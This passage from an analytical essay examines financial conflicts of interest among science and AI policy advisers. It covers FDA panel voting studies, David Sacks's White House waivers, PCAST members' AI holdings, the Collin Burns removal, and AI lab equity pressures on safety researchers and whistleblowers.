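HHS promised in February to study the rules' effects on hiring and retention. David Schwartz, whom the NIH had recruited from Duke University to run its environmental health institute, postponed his arrival because of the rules. James Battey, the director of the NIH's deafness institute, announced that he would leave over the limits on shares, but he stayed after the August revision.

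In an NIH survey released in 2006, nearly 40% of the agency's tenured and tenure-track scientists said they were looking for another job, or considering it, because of the ethics rules. The figure is high, but it reflects the stated plans of annoyed employees and does not show how many left, or how many would have left anyway.

For *Tightening Conflict-of-Interest Policies* (2010), Zinner and colleagues surveyed NIH scientists a few years later. The proportion with any industry relationship had fallen from about 52% to 33%. About 80% thought the rules were too restrictive, and most thought they made the agency's work harder. But the researchers found that the rules had no effect on the usual measures of productivity, such as publications.

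The rules therefore reduced company ties, and the NIH kept functioning. Some scientists may still have left or decided not to apply because of the rules, and a survey of current staff would miss them. There is also little evidence about the effects of banning thousands of scientists from holding shares, because the NIH softened that part of the rules within seven months.

### Votes on drug safety

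The FDA's advisory panels provide better evidence on whether conflicts affect advice, because their members vote in public on specific questions. The FDA does not have to follow their votes, though it often does.

In February 2005 a panel of 32 considered three painkillers that had been linked to heart attacks. It voted 17 to 13 that Bextra should stay on the market, and 17 to 15 that Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn, could return. Harris and Berenson reported in the New York Times article *10 Voters on Panel Backing Pain Pills Had Industry Ties* (2005) that ten members had ties to the drugs' makers. Those ten voted 9 to 1 in favour of each drug. Without them, the panel would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx. The FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra that April anyway, and Vioxx never returned.

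Peter Lurie and colleagues at Public Citizen, a consumer group that often criticises the drug industry, looked for a pattern beyond that one meeting. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006), they examined the records of 221 meetings of 16 committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Of the voters, 28% disclosed a conflict, but the FDA excluded only 1% of members because of one.

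Lurie and colleagues then recalculated the votes on specific drugs without the conflicted members. In most meetings the margin became less favourable to the drug, but the majority position never changed. The same happened when they removed only the members with ties to a competitor, who might have been expected to vote against the drug. One explanation is that scientists who work with companies tend to be more optimistic about new drugs, whoever makes them.

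Both supporters and opponents of strict rules could cite these results. If conflicts did not change the outcome of any vote, strict rules would have achieved little in those four years, but removing the conflicted members would also have done little harm, at least to the votes. On a panel of 12, excluding 28% would remove three or four people. The discussion might still suffer without their knowledge, and a count of votes cannot measure that loss.

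### The cap on waivers and the empty seats

In 2007, Congress sided with the critics and passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. It required the FDA to cut its rate of waivers for panel members by 5% of the 2007 rate each year, down to 75% of that rate in 2012. If the agency had granted 100 waivers for every 1,000 places in 2007, it could grant at most 75 per 1,000 in 2012. The FDA added its own limit in 2008, generally excluding anyone with more than $50,000 at stake.

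Drug companies and some patient groups argued that the rules kept the best experts away and left seats vacant. They worried most about rare diseases, where the few doctors who understand a condition may all have worked with the companies developing treatments for it. The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 removed the cap on waivers and left the FDA with the ordinary tests in section 208.

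The argument about rare diseases is strong, and it resembles the problem Gore described in 1982, when he feared that every expert on recombinant DNA would have a stake in the industry. But the cap on waivers is unconvincing as a general explanation for the vacancies. *Uncapping Conflict of Interest?* (Wood and Mador, 2013) found that the FDA had granted far fewer waivers than the law allowed, so the cap cannot have forced the agency to turn anyone down.

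The rules could still have discouraged people in other ways: officials may have stopped asking for waivers, and experts may have disliked the paperwork or the publicity. But a government could address those problems with faster reviews and wider recruitment, without admitting more members with large conflicts of interest.

### One company or several

Genevieve Pham-Kanter published a larger study after the repeal, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). She analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 drug panel members between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review from those who also had ties to its competitors.

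Members with ties only to the drug's maker had odds of voting for it that were 1.49 times those of members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting in favour, a member with ties only to the maker would have a chance of about 60%. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had odds almost five times those of members with no ties, which would raise the same 50% chance to about 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with none.

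This pattern suggests that a cap on waivers was a crude tool, because it treated a consultant to six companies the same as an adviser to only one. A better rule might exclude people with a tie to a single company and be more lenient with the rest. However, selection could explain the result, as in the studies of engineered crops. The FDA had also screened the members, so the results do not show how people with the largest stakes would have voted. The clearest effect came from advisory board seats, so it does not measure the effect of shares alone.

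The leniency towards people with several ties probably should not extend to advice on the safety of a whole technology, where rival companies tend to want the same answer. A scientist with shares in five biotechnology companies could have lost more from a strict rule on recombinant DNA than a scientist with shares in one.

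## AI advisers to governments and their holdings

The conflict of interest law that covers a scientist on a drug panel also covers people who advise the White House on AI. The best-documented case is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He sold some large holdings, kept stakes in hundreds of technology companies and helped shape AI policy under a waiver. In April 2026 the researcher Collin Burns lost a federal post within days, reportedly because he used to work at the AI company Anthropic. He had reportedly given up shares in the company.

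### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Sacks started Craft Ventures in 2017, and the firm has invested in hundreds of start-ups. Trump's team asked him to join the administration, and he agreed on condition that he could keep working at Craft, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). He became an unpaid special government employee. In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, cited reports that he did not want to divest from Craft or take a full-time job that required Senate confirmation. The nominee for US Chief Technology Officer, who did need confirmation, had to set out his recusals in a letter published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025).

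Sacks received two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. Both relied on the "not so substantial" test available to any federal employee.

The White House counsel, David Warrington, issued the cryptocurrency waiver on 5 March 2025. By then Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, of which at least $85 million was his own. Weiss (2025) lists Bitcoin among their earlier holdings, along with shares in the exchange Coinbase and the broker Robinhood. Sacks kept stakes in private crypto companies through Craft. These stakes were hard to sell and made up less than 3.8% of his investments. The White House acknowledged that his work could change their value, but reasoned that they were too small a part of his wealth to sway him.

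Sacks's total investments were not public, so nobody outside the government could tell how much 3.8% of them was worth. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) describes him as a billionaire. If his investments came to $1 billion, 3.8% would be $38 million. By comparison, the general exemption for small holdings let an adviser on industry-wide rules own up to $50,000 of listed shares in the affected companies.

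Measuring a stake against an adviser's wealth makes some sense, because losing $38 million would hurt a billionaire less than losing $500,000 would hurt most professors, but it allows richer advisers to hold larger stakes. The law also lets officials consider the stake's dollar value and how much discretion the job involves. Both counted against Sacks, who was helping to set policy for the whole industry.

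The AI waiver appeared online on 13 June 2025, Axios (2025) reported the next day. The New York Times dates both waivers to March, but *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dates the AI waiver to June. If the March date is right, Sacks worked under the waiver for more than two months before the public could read it.

The waiver said that he had sold, or was selling, stakes in companies including Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House said he had sold or started selling "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that might raise a concern. The New York Times reviewed his filings and found that he still had 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft. It counted 449 of them as stakes in companies with ties to AI.

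Both figures can be true, because they depend on what counts as an AI company. The waiver labelled only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although 41 of the 449 had "AI" in their names. According to the waiver, AI did not yet play a significant part in the main business of many of the software companies. If the White House thought those companies raised no concern, the 99% may not have included them.

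The newspaper's count, by contrast, is too broad. It was based on companies' websites, and by 2025 a great many software companies advertised some AI feature, so it will include firms that AI policy barely affects. It also measures the number of companies rather than the value of his stakes. Hundreds of small stakes could be worth less than the xAI shares he gave up, but outsiders could not check because his filings did not give the value of what he kept or the dates of his sales.

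The waiver's weakest point is its prediction that many of the software companies were likely to use AI "at some point in the future". Venture capitalists buy shares for what a company may become, so a policy that makes AI cheaper or less regulated can raise the value of a stake in one of these companies well before the company uses AI in its main business.

### The November 2025 investigation and the reply

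The New York Times argued in an investigation published on 30 November 2025 that Sacks had backed policies that helped his friends and many of his own investments. The evidence is stronger for some policies than for others.

The biggest policy was on chip exports, where Sacks worked to remove Biden-era limits on selling American AI chips abroad. In May 2025 he helped strike a deal to send 500,000 chips, mostly made by Nvidia, to the United Arab Emirates. Some White House officials feared that China would gain access to the technology. Analysts thought Nvidia might make up to $200 billion from the sales. The investigation did not report that Sacks owned Nvidia shares, but it argued that spreading Nvidia's chips would expand the AI industry and so help the companies he had invested in. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that none of his holdings benefited from the deal.

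The link was closer for BitGo, a cryptocurrency company. Craft owned 7.8% of it, a stake worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. Sacks promoted a law to regulate stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies meant to keep a constant price. After it passed in July 2025, BitGo advertised that its service "fit perfectly" with the new rules, and in September it filed to sell shares to the public. Hoffman replied that the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo. That may be true, but a law that helps the whole industry also benefits Craft as a part-owner of BitGo.

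The waiver allowed this because, as quoted by The Lever, it covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, meaning rules for the industry rather than decisions about one company. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to an advance presidential pardon. Her better argument is that they lacked a rigorous, objective analysis of the conflict. The pardon comparison could apply to any waiver, since all waivers permit what would otherwise be a crime.

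Sacks responded to the New York Times report in an X post headed "INSIDE NYT'S HOAX FACTORY", saying that his side had debunked the newspaper's accusations during months of fact-checking. He also called the report a "nothing burger", according to SFist (2025), and hired a defamation law firm to write to the newspaper, which stood by its reporting. On his podcast he said the job had cost him money because he had divested "hundreds of millions of dollars" of promising investments.

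Selling was a real sacrifice if those companies kept growing, as Sacks says, and more than many advisers have done, but it doesn't remove the incentive created by the holdings he kept. Sacks also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. According to Warren's letter, the cryptocurrency waiver stated only that the White House had consulted the office and that the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House. Trump had fired the office's director a month before that waiver.

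None of this shows that the shares changed Sacks's advice. He had spent much of his career investing in technology companies, and he would probably have favoured light regulation and more exports even if he had owned no shares in them. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a fierce opponent of Sacks's policies, told Michigan Public that his bigger problem was with Sacks's judgment, not his conflicts of interest, and selling every share would not address that objection.

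### The 130-day limit

Sacks had said that he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Half of every five-day week for a year comes to 130 days, the most a special government employee can serve, so any weekend work would have put him over the limit.

In September 2025, Senator Warren and seven other members of Congress asked the administration's AI and crypto adviser how many days he had worked. They pointed out that the administration had already lasted 167 business days (Senator Warren's office, 2025). The White House said it counted only the days he worked in that role. Under the ethics office's guidance, any day with more than trivial work counts, so the lawyers would also have needed to know about emails and phone calls from California. The number of days was not public.

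The limit on days matters because the lighter rules for these advisers assume that the work is temporary. According to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026), Sacks left the post in March 2026 because he had used up his allowed days, which were not consecutive. By then he had been advising the president for 14 months.

He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside experts who advise the White House. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that he had stepped back from day-to-day policy. He still took part in policy debates. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that in July he opposed a push to restrict Chinese AI models. He said the push mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly" that wanted to eliminate open-source competition.

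Sacks's investments in AI may have given him a financial reason not to side with the two leading American labs. Craft's investments include start-ups such as Replit, which makes an AI coding tool, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models generally gain when models are cheap, and Chinese models cost far less than American ones. Many people without any shares agree with his position, however.

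### The President's Council

Trump named the first 13 members of the council on 25 March 2026. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found only one university scientist among them, the physicist John Martinis. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served were university scientists, and most industry members were research chiefs or chief technology officers. This time nearly all were current or former chief executives.

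R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026) concluded that all 13 had a financial interest in the growth of AI. That seems a little broad, since the council includes the heads of a nuclear power company and a fusion start-up, whose interest is presumably that data centres need electricity. Eight members have a more direct interest:

| Member | Main tie to AI | Estimated wealth, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
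| Sergey Brin | Co-founder of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet | $220 billion |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta | $191 billion |
| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman of Oracle, which supplies computing power to OpenAI | $186 billion |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive of Dell, which sells AI servers | $140 billion |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | $137 billion |
| Safra Catz | Vice chair of Oracle | $2.9 billion |
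| Marc Andreessen | Partner in a venture capital firm that owns part of OpenAI | $1.9 billion |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive of the chip maker AMD | $1.3 billion |

The last three estimates come from a second article by R&D World (2026). All the figures are for total wealth, so they overstate the AI holdings, but for a founder like Huang the difference is probably small. If nearly all his wealth is in Nvidia shares, a rule that lowered their price by 1% would cost him over $1 billion. Andreessen's own fortune is much smaller, but his firm has at least 125 active investments in AI companies, according to the Revolving Door Project.

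Outside members of the council have traditionally served as special government employees, which makes them subject to section 208. How much this restricts them depends on what they discuss. Sacks said the council would recommend policies to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. Advice that general is probably not a "particular matter", so Huang could give it without a waiver. A recommendation that the government test every new frontier model before release would be a particular matter, because it would focus on a small and distinct class of companies. Zuckerberg would need a waiver to take part in that discussion. The exemption for advisers who work in an affected industry would cover his job at Meta but not his shares.

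The council has since taken on this kind of question. In November 2026 the White House said that Trump had asked the council for a report on the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Recusal would hardly work, since it could remove more than half of the original members. The other option is the waiver for advisory committees, which depends on how much the government needs the member. An official could make a good case that the government needs Huang's or Su's knowledge of chips, but it would be harder to argue that it needed eight people with such interests and only one university scientist.

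The members' interests are at least obvious. Readers of the report will know without a disclosure form that Zuckerberg owns part of Meta. But they can't easily correct for a bias that most of the members share, and the members' companies would probably all oppose an expensive safety rule, though they compete fiercely on other matters. Gore said in 1982 that Congress needed a reasonably neutral source of advice. The president could have appointed more neutral members, as earlier presidents did. He still can, because the council may have up to 24 members, and the White House promised more appointments when it announced the first 13.

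A month before those appointments, House members wrote to Sacks and his co-chair, Michael Kratsios, to ask for more transparency about the council (Office of Representative Foushee, 2026). The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not require committee members to publish their holdings.

### The removal of Collin Burns

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests new AI models for risks to national security. In April 2026 the department chose Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center.

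Accounts of what happened next differ. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The newspaper's anonymous sources said that officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, and that some senior figures had not known of his selection in advance. Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked someone else. Her article originally said that he would leave the centre, but a correction removed this. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since a new official's first week can be mostly onboarding. The Associated Press later wrote that the government had hired and then fired him.

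The claim about Burns's shares comes from Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. Ball wrote on social media that Burns had relocated and given up valuable Anthropic shares to take the job, and had been "rewarded by his country with a punch in the face". The published extracts of the post include no amount and don't make clear whether Burns sold the shares or forfeited some he had not yet earned. The reports include no confirmation from Burns or Anthropic. The claim is still plausible, because section 208 would have made it very hard for an Anthropic shareholder to run an office that tested Anthropic's models.

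If Burns did give up the shares, that ended his financial interest in Anthropic's success, but not his friendships there, his opinion of the company or any beliefs about AI he had formed while working for it. These might affect how someone judges a former employer's model, and federal ethics rules have a milder remedy for them than divestment. For a year, new officials are generally expected to stay out of matters in which a former employer is a party if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. Recusal would have been awkward at this centre because only a handful of companies make the models it tests, but a deputy could have handled Anthropic's.

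The officials may have objected to Burns's connection with a company in a political fight, rather than to possible bias in the tests. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk. Ball thought it obvious that the government had "bumped" Burns for his association with Anthropic. If so, no safeguard against conflicts of interest could have satisfied the officials.

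Sacks kept hundreds of investments and advised the president for over a year, while Burns apparently gave up his shares and lost the job almost immediately. Other researchers could reasonably conclude that divesting is expensive and would not protect them from losing the job. That is a problem for a government that needs people who understand frontier models. Most of those people have worked at a frontier lab, and many own shares in one.

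Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had spent his career in government and academia. He resigned in July after about three months (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). By November the centre had a new name, an acting director and a budget of $10 million a year, and it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Even advisers who own no shares can be prevented from telling the public what they have found.

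### Ties through a funder

Critics of the Biden administration complained about a more distant tie. Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser in 2021 and 2022, hired Benjamin Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded. The think tank had received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) set out these links using government documents.

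Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such limits. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, argued that advisers recruited in this way were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

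The case is much weaker than the one against Sacks. The Examiner did not report that either adviser owned shares in Anthropic, and neither stood to gain directly if its value rose. A funder may also support people who already agree with it, as the Examiner acknowledged. But a foundation that pays for many of the experts in a small field can affect which views a government hears. Section 208 covers the interests of an adviser's employer, here Georgetown, but not those of the employer's donors. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He gave up his own gain, but the charity would still benefit if Anthropic did well.

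### Ian Hogarth and the British taskforce

Britain had to deal with an adviser's AI investments two years before the United States did. In June 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth to chair its new taskforce on the most capable AI models. Hogarth was an entrepreneur who had invested in many AI companies, including Anthropic. Two months before his appointment, he had written in the Financial Times that companies should slow down the race to build "God-like" AI.

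Hogarth and the government agreed on mitigations before he began the work. These reportedly included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) or tools to make those models safe. Including safety tools was sensible because an investor in them could profit from strict testing rules, just as an investor in a lab could profit from weak ones, and Hogarth was known for his warnings.

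The department that had appointed the chair was responsible for checking, so Britain relied on the good faith of officials much as the White House did. The main difference is that Britain had the chair sell the stakes closest to the taskforce's work, while the White House let Sacks keep 11 investments that it had labelled as AI interests.

A venture capitalist who sells their own shares can still have a conflict of interest through a fund. Hogarth was also a partner in an investment fund, Plural, and a partner usually shares in a fund's profits without being free to sell its investments. Sacks had the same problem at Craft. An adviser in that position can leave the fund, give up the profits from the relevant companies or stay out of decisions that affect those companies.

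### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union made independence a condition of appointment to the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The AI Act, a 2024 law, set up the panel. Implementing Regulation 2025/454, which the Commission adopted in March 2025, contains the panel's detailed rules and allows up to 60 experts.

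Under Article 68 of the act, the experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and may not take instructions from anyone. Each must make a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. The act does not require anyone to sell shares, but a candidate with a significant stake in a frontier lab could hardly be independent of it, and so in practice would have to sell or stay off the panel.

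Besides writing reports, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert that a model may pose a risk across the Union, and the Commission can then investigate the company. The strict condition guards against experts who could profit from raising a false alarm because they own shares in a rival, or from keeping quiet because they own shares in the company itself.

The requirement that experts be "independent" is less precise than a dollar limit, so the AI Office has to decide whether it rules out a small shareholding, a research grant or free computing time from a provider. The test also doesn't specifically cover former employers, so someone in Burns's position might qualify after giving up the shares. It could also be hard to find 60 experts who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies, especially since the labs hire so many of the best researchers.

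Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang could not sit on the European panel while they kept their holdings. The panel would lose their knowledge as members but could still question them as witnesses, and everyone would know whose interests they had in mind when they answered.

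## AI safety researchers with shares in AI companies

Frontier labs pay their staff partly in equity, so many AI safety researchers own part of a company that builds AI. In the 1970s, a biologist usually had to found or advise a company to get shares in it, but an AI safety researcher can get them by taking an ordinary job at a lab.

### How labs pay in equity

A lab usually grants a new employee shares, options or similar units that vest over several years, meaning the employee earns the right to keep them in stages. Suppose a safety researcher joins with a grant of 10,000 shares priced at $400 each, and a quarter vest every year. After two years the researcher owns 5,000 shares and has 5,000 left to vest. If the price has tripled to $1,200, each half is worth $6 million.

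Suppose the researcher warns publicly that the lab's next model is dangerous. If the warning lowers the share price by 1%, the researcher loses $120,000. Being fired would cost the researcher the unvested half of the shares, worth $6 million. An employee may therefore have much more to fear from the employer than from a fall in the share price, while an outside adviser whose shares have all vested mainly has to worry about the share price.

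Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Staff generally need the company's permission and often have to wait for it to arrange a sale to investors. Some Anthropic employees had already sold shares privately before the company applied to list, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote that she would have sold her OpenAI equity sooner but had only intermittent chances to do so. OpenAI did not let her donate the equity, put it in a donor-advised fund (an account for later gifts to charity) or give it to another employee.

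In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity she had. The pledge partly substitutes for divestment, since someone with a $1 million stake would keep only $200,000. But some of the incentive remains, because a donor who cares about a charity will want it to receive more.

A pledge to donate wealth also does less to reduce a conflict of interest when the stake is very large. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He owns about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the company were worth $1 trillion, his stake would be worth $20 billion, and he would keep $4 billion after giving away 80%.

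### What a stock market listing changes

Both leading American labs have applied to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) filed its registration publicly on 26 October, before setting a price or the number of shares, and plans to list on Nasdaq as ANT. By mid-November it had a website for the offering with a video presentation for investors, and it reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion.

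OpenAI is further behind. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing to 2027, calling this an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company had also cut the valuation it sought from private investors from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because they had shown less interest than it expected.

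A stock market listing makes it much easier for employees to divest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that going public could let Anthropic's employees sell equity they had earned, although companies usually make staff wait some months first. But a safety researcher who has just found a serious flaw in an unreleased model may know something that would move the share price, and selling shares on the basis of such information is illegal. The researchers with the most important warnings may therefore be unable to divest when their conflict of interest is greatest. They could partly avoid this by arranging in advance to sell on a fixed schedule.

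A public listing would also change how federal ethics law treats former employees. The exemptions for small holdings cover only listed shares, so a federal adviser with $20,000 of unlisted Anthropic shares would need a waiver to work on a safety rule for frontier labs. If the shares were listed, the adviser could probably work on the rule without a waiver.

Anthropic's shares may also give staff some say in how the company is run. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, concluded from the prospectus that the founders would largely keep control through a special class of share. He also concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to give people without a financial stake a role in governing it. At Penn, James Wilson's shares in Genovo carried no votes, so his conflict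 was purely financial. Anthropic employees could have both a financial interest in the company's decisions and a vote on who controls it.

### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI once used its former employees' equity to discourage them from criticising it. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and that the agreement barred them from mentioning the promise. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. Other company documents let OpenAI bar former employees from the sales where they could turn their equity into cash.

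These terms created a much stronger incentive to stay silent than ordinary share ownership. A critic who owned $1 million of OpenAI equity would lose $10,000 if the criticism lowered the equity's value by 1%, but under the exit papers the same person could lose the whole million. Barnes thought suing someone for reasonable criticism about safety would be against OpenAI's interests. She was probably right, but OpenAI could cancel a critic's equity without suing.

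Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its models approached human abilities. He refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticizing OpenAI, although refusing meant he could lose his vested equity. The New York Times put that equity at about $1.7 million, which was most of his family's wealth.

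After Vox's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the threat in the exit papers, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back equity. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also released them from their promise not to disparage it, except where the promise bound both sides.

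Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is good evidence that he meant what he said, because he expected to lose a great deal of money by it. It is much weaker evidence of how former employees usually behaved. Those who signed could not reveal that they had, so outsiders could not count them or tell whether a former researcher kept quiet because they were satisfied with the company or because they feared losing the money.

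In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported their claim that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. The signatories asked labs to stop using agreements that prevent people from criticizing them over risks, and stop threatening people's vested equity. By then OpenAI had agreed to most of this for its own former staff, but no law required other labs to do the same.

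### Legal protection for staff who warn

California's protections for whistleblowers at frontier labs took effect in January 2026, and Illinois passed its own that year. New York's law on frontier models has no such protections, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) forbids a lab to make or enforce a contract that stops certain employees from reporting a danger, or to retaliate against them for reporting it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, which does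 not include a fall in share prices. Large labs must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company, and must tell them each month what it is doing in response.

In principle, this would help the researcher with $6 million of unvested shares. Firing the researcher for telling the state about a dangerous model would be retaliation. But the researcher would still have to show that the lab fired them for the report, and might wait years for any compensation.

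It is less clear that the act would have helped Kokotajlo. The act covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and he worked on governance. It protects reports to state and federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but he wanted to be free to speak publicly. He had also lost confidence in the company as a whole, and saying so may not count as reporting a specific danger. OpenAI's promise of May 2024 may still offer more protection than the Illinois law to someone who wants to criticise the company in a newspaper.

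### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

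Most of these people presumably owned shares in their employers, and some owned a great deal. They signed when their shares were already valuable and two of their employers were preparing to go public, whereas Herbert Boyer signed the 1974 call for a pause before he had a company. This is fairly strong evidence that people with shares in a technology company don't always play down the technology's dangers.

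The letter is much weaker evidence that equity has no effect on what the signers say, because signing did not put them in conflict with their employers. Amodei signed it, and OpenAI issued a statement of support, which Mowshowitz quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An employee who publicly agreed with the chief executive had little reason to worry about unvested shares.

The letter also asked for something that would cost shareholders relatively little. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but if the government slows every lab, each roughly keeps its place, and the leaders might even benefit because smaller competitors could find it harder to catch up. Anthropic seems to make this distinction. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will accept other limits on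 its pace only if they apply across the industry.

The decision not to sign is harder to interpret. If 13,000 people at these companies worked on frontier models, an invented figure, about one in ten would have signed. The others might have disagreed with the letter, never seen it, disliked open letters or worried about their shares, and a list of signatures cannot show which. A better test would be a proposal that hurt only the employees' own lab, such as delaying its next model. If employees with a lot of unvested equity were less likely to support it than colleagues in similar jobs with little, that would suggest that the shares influenced them.

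### Whether safety staff should own shares at all

Some critics think that people who judge whether a lab's models are safe should not own its equity, because they could lose a fortune if they find that further training is too dangerous. Medical schools applied the same reasoning after Jesse Gelsinger's death, when they adopted a presumption that researchers with a significant financial interest in a trial should not run it.

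The usual objection to withholding equity from safety staff is that it would make good researchers harder to recruit and keep. Equity is a large part of pay at the labs, so safety staff would earn much less than staff who make models more capable. Some good researchers who care about both safety and money might move to other work. The lab could then end up with safety staff who have no conflict of interest but are not as good at finding problems.

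That is a good argument against paying safety staff less, but a lab could avoid both problems by paying the people who make the most important safety judgments in cash. A small biotechnology company in 1989 could reasonably say it didn't have the cash. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so it could afford to pay a few dozen people this way. They would miss any later rise in the share price, and might want higher pay in return. Cash would remove the pressure that comes from holding shares, but not the larger pressure of depending on the lab for their jobs. The lab could reduce that pressure by making them hard to fire.

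A lab's own staff have an obvious interest, because anyone who reads a safety report from Anthropic knows who paid for it. The interests of people outside the labs who advise governments or run companies can be harder to judge.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and to hire outside auditors every year. Hendrycks had also helped to found Gray Swan, a start-up that sold tools for testing AI models and protecting them from misuse. It launched publicly in July 2024, while the legislature was considering the bill.

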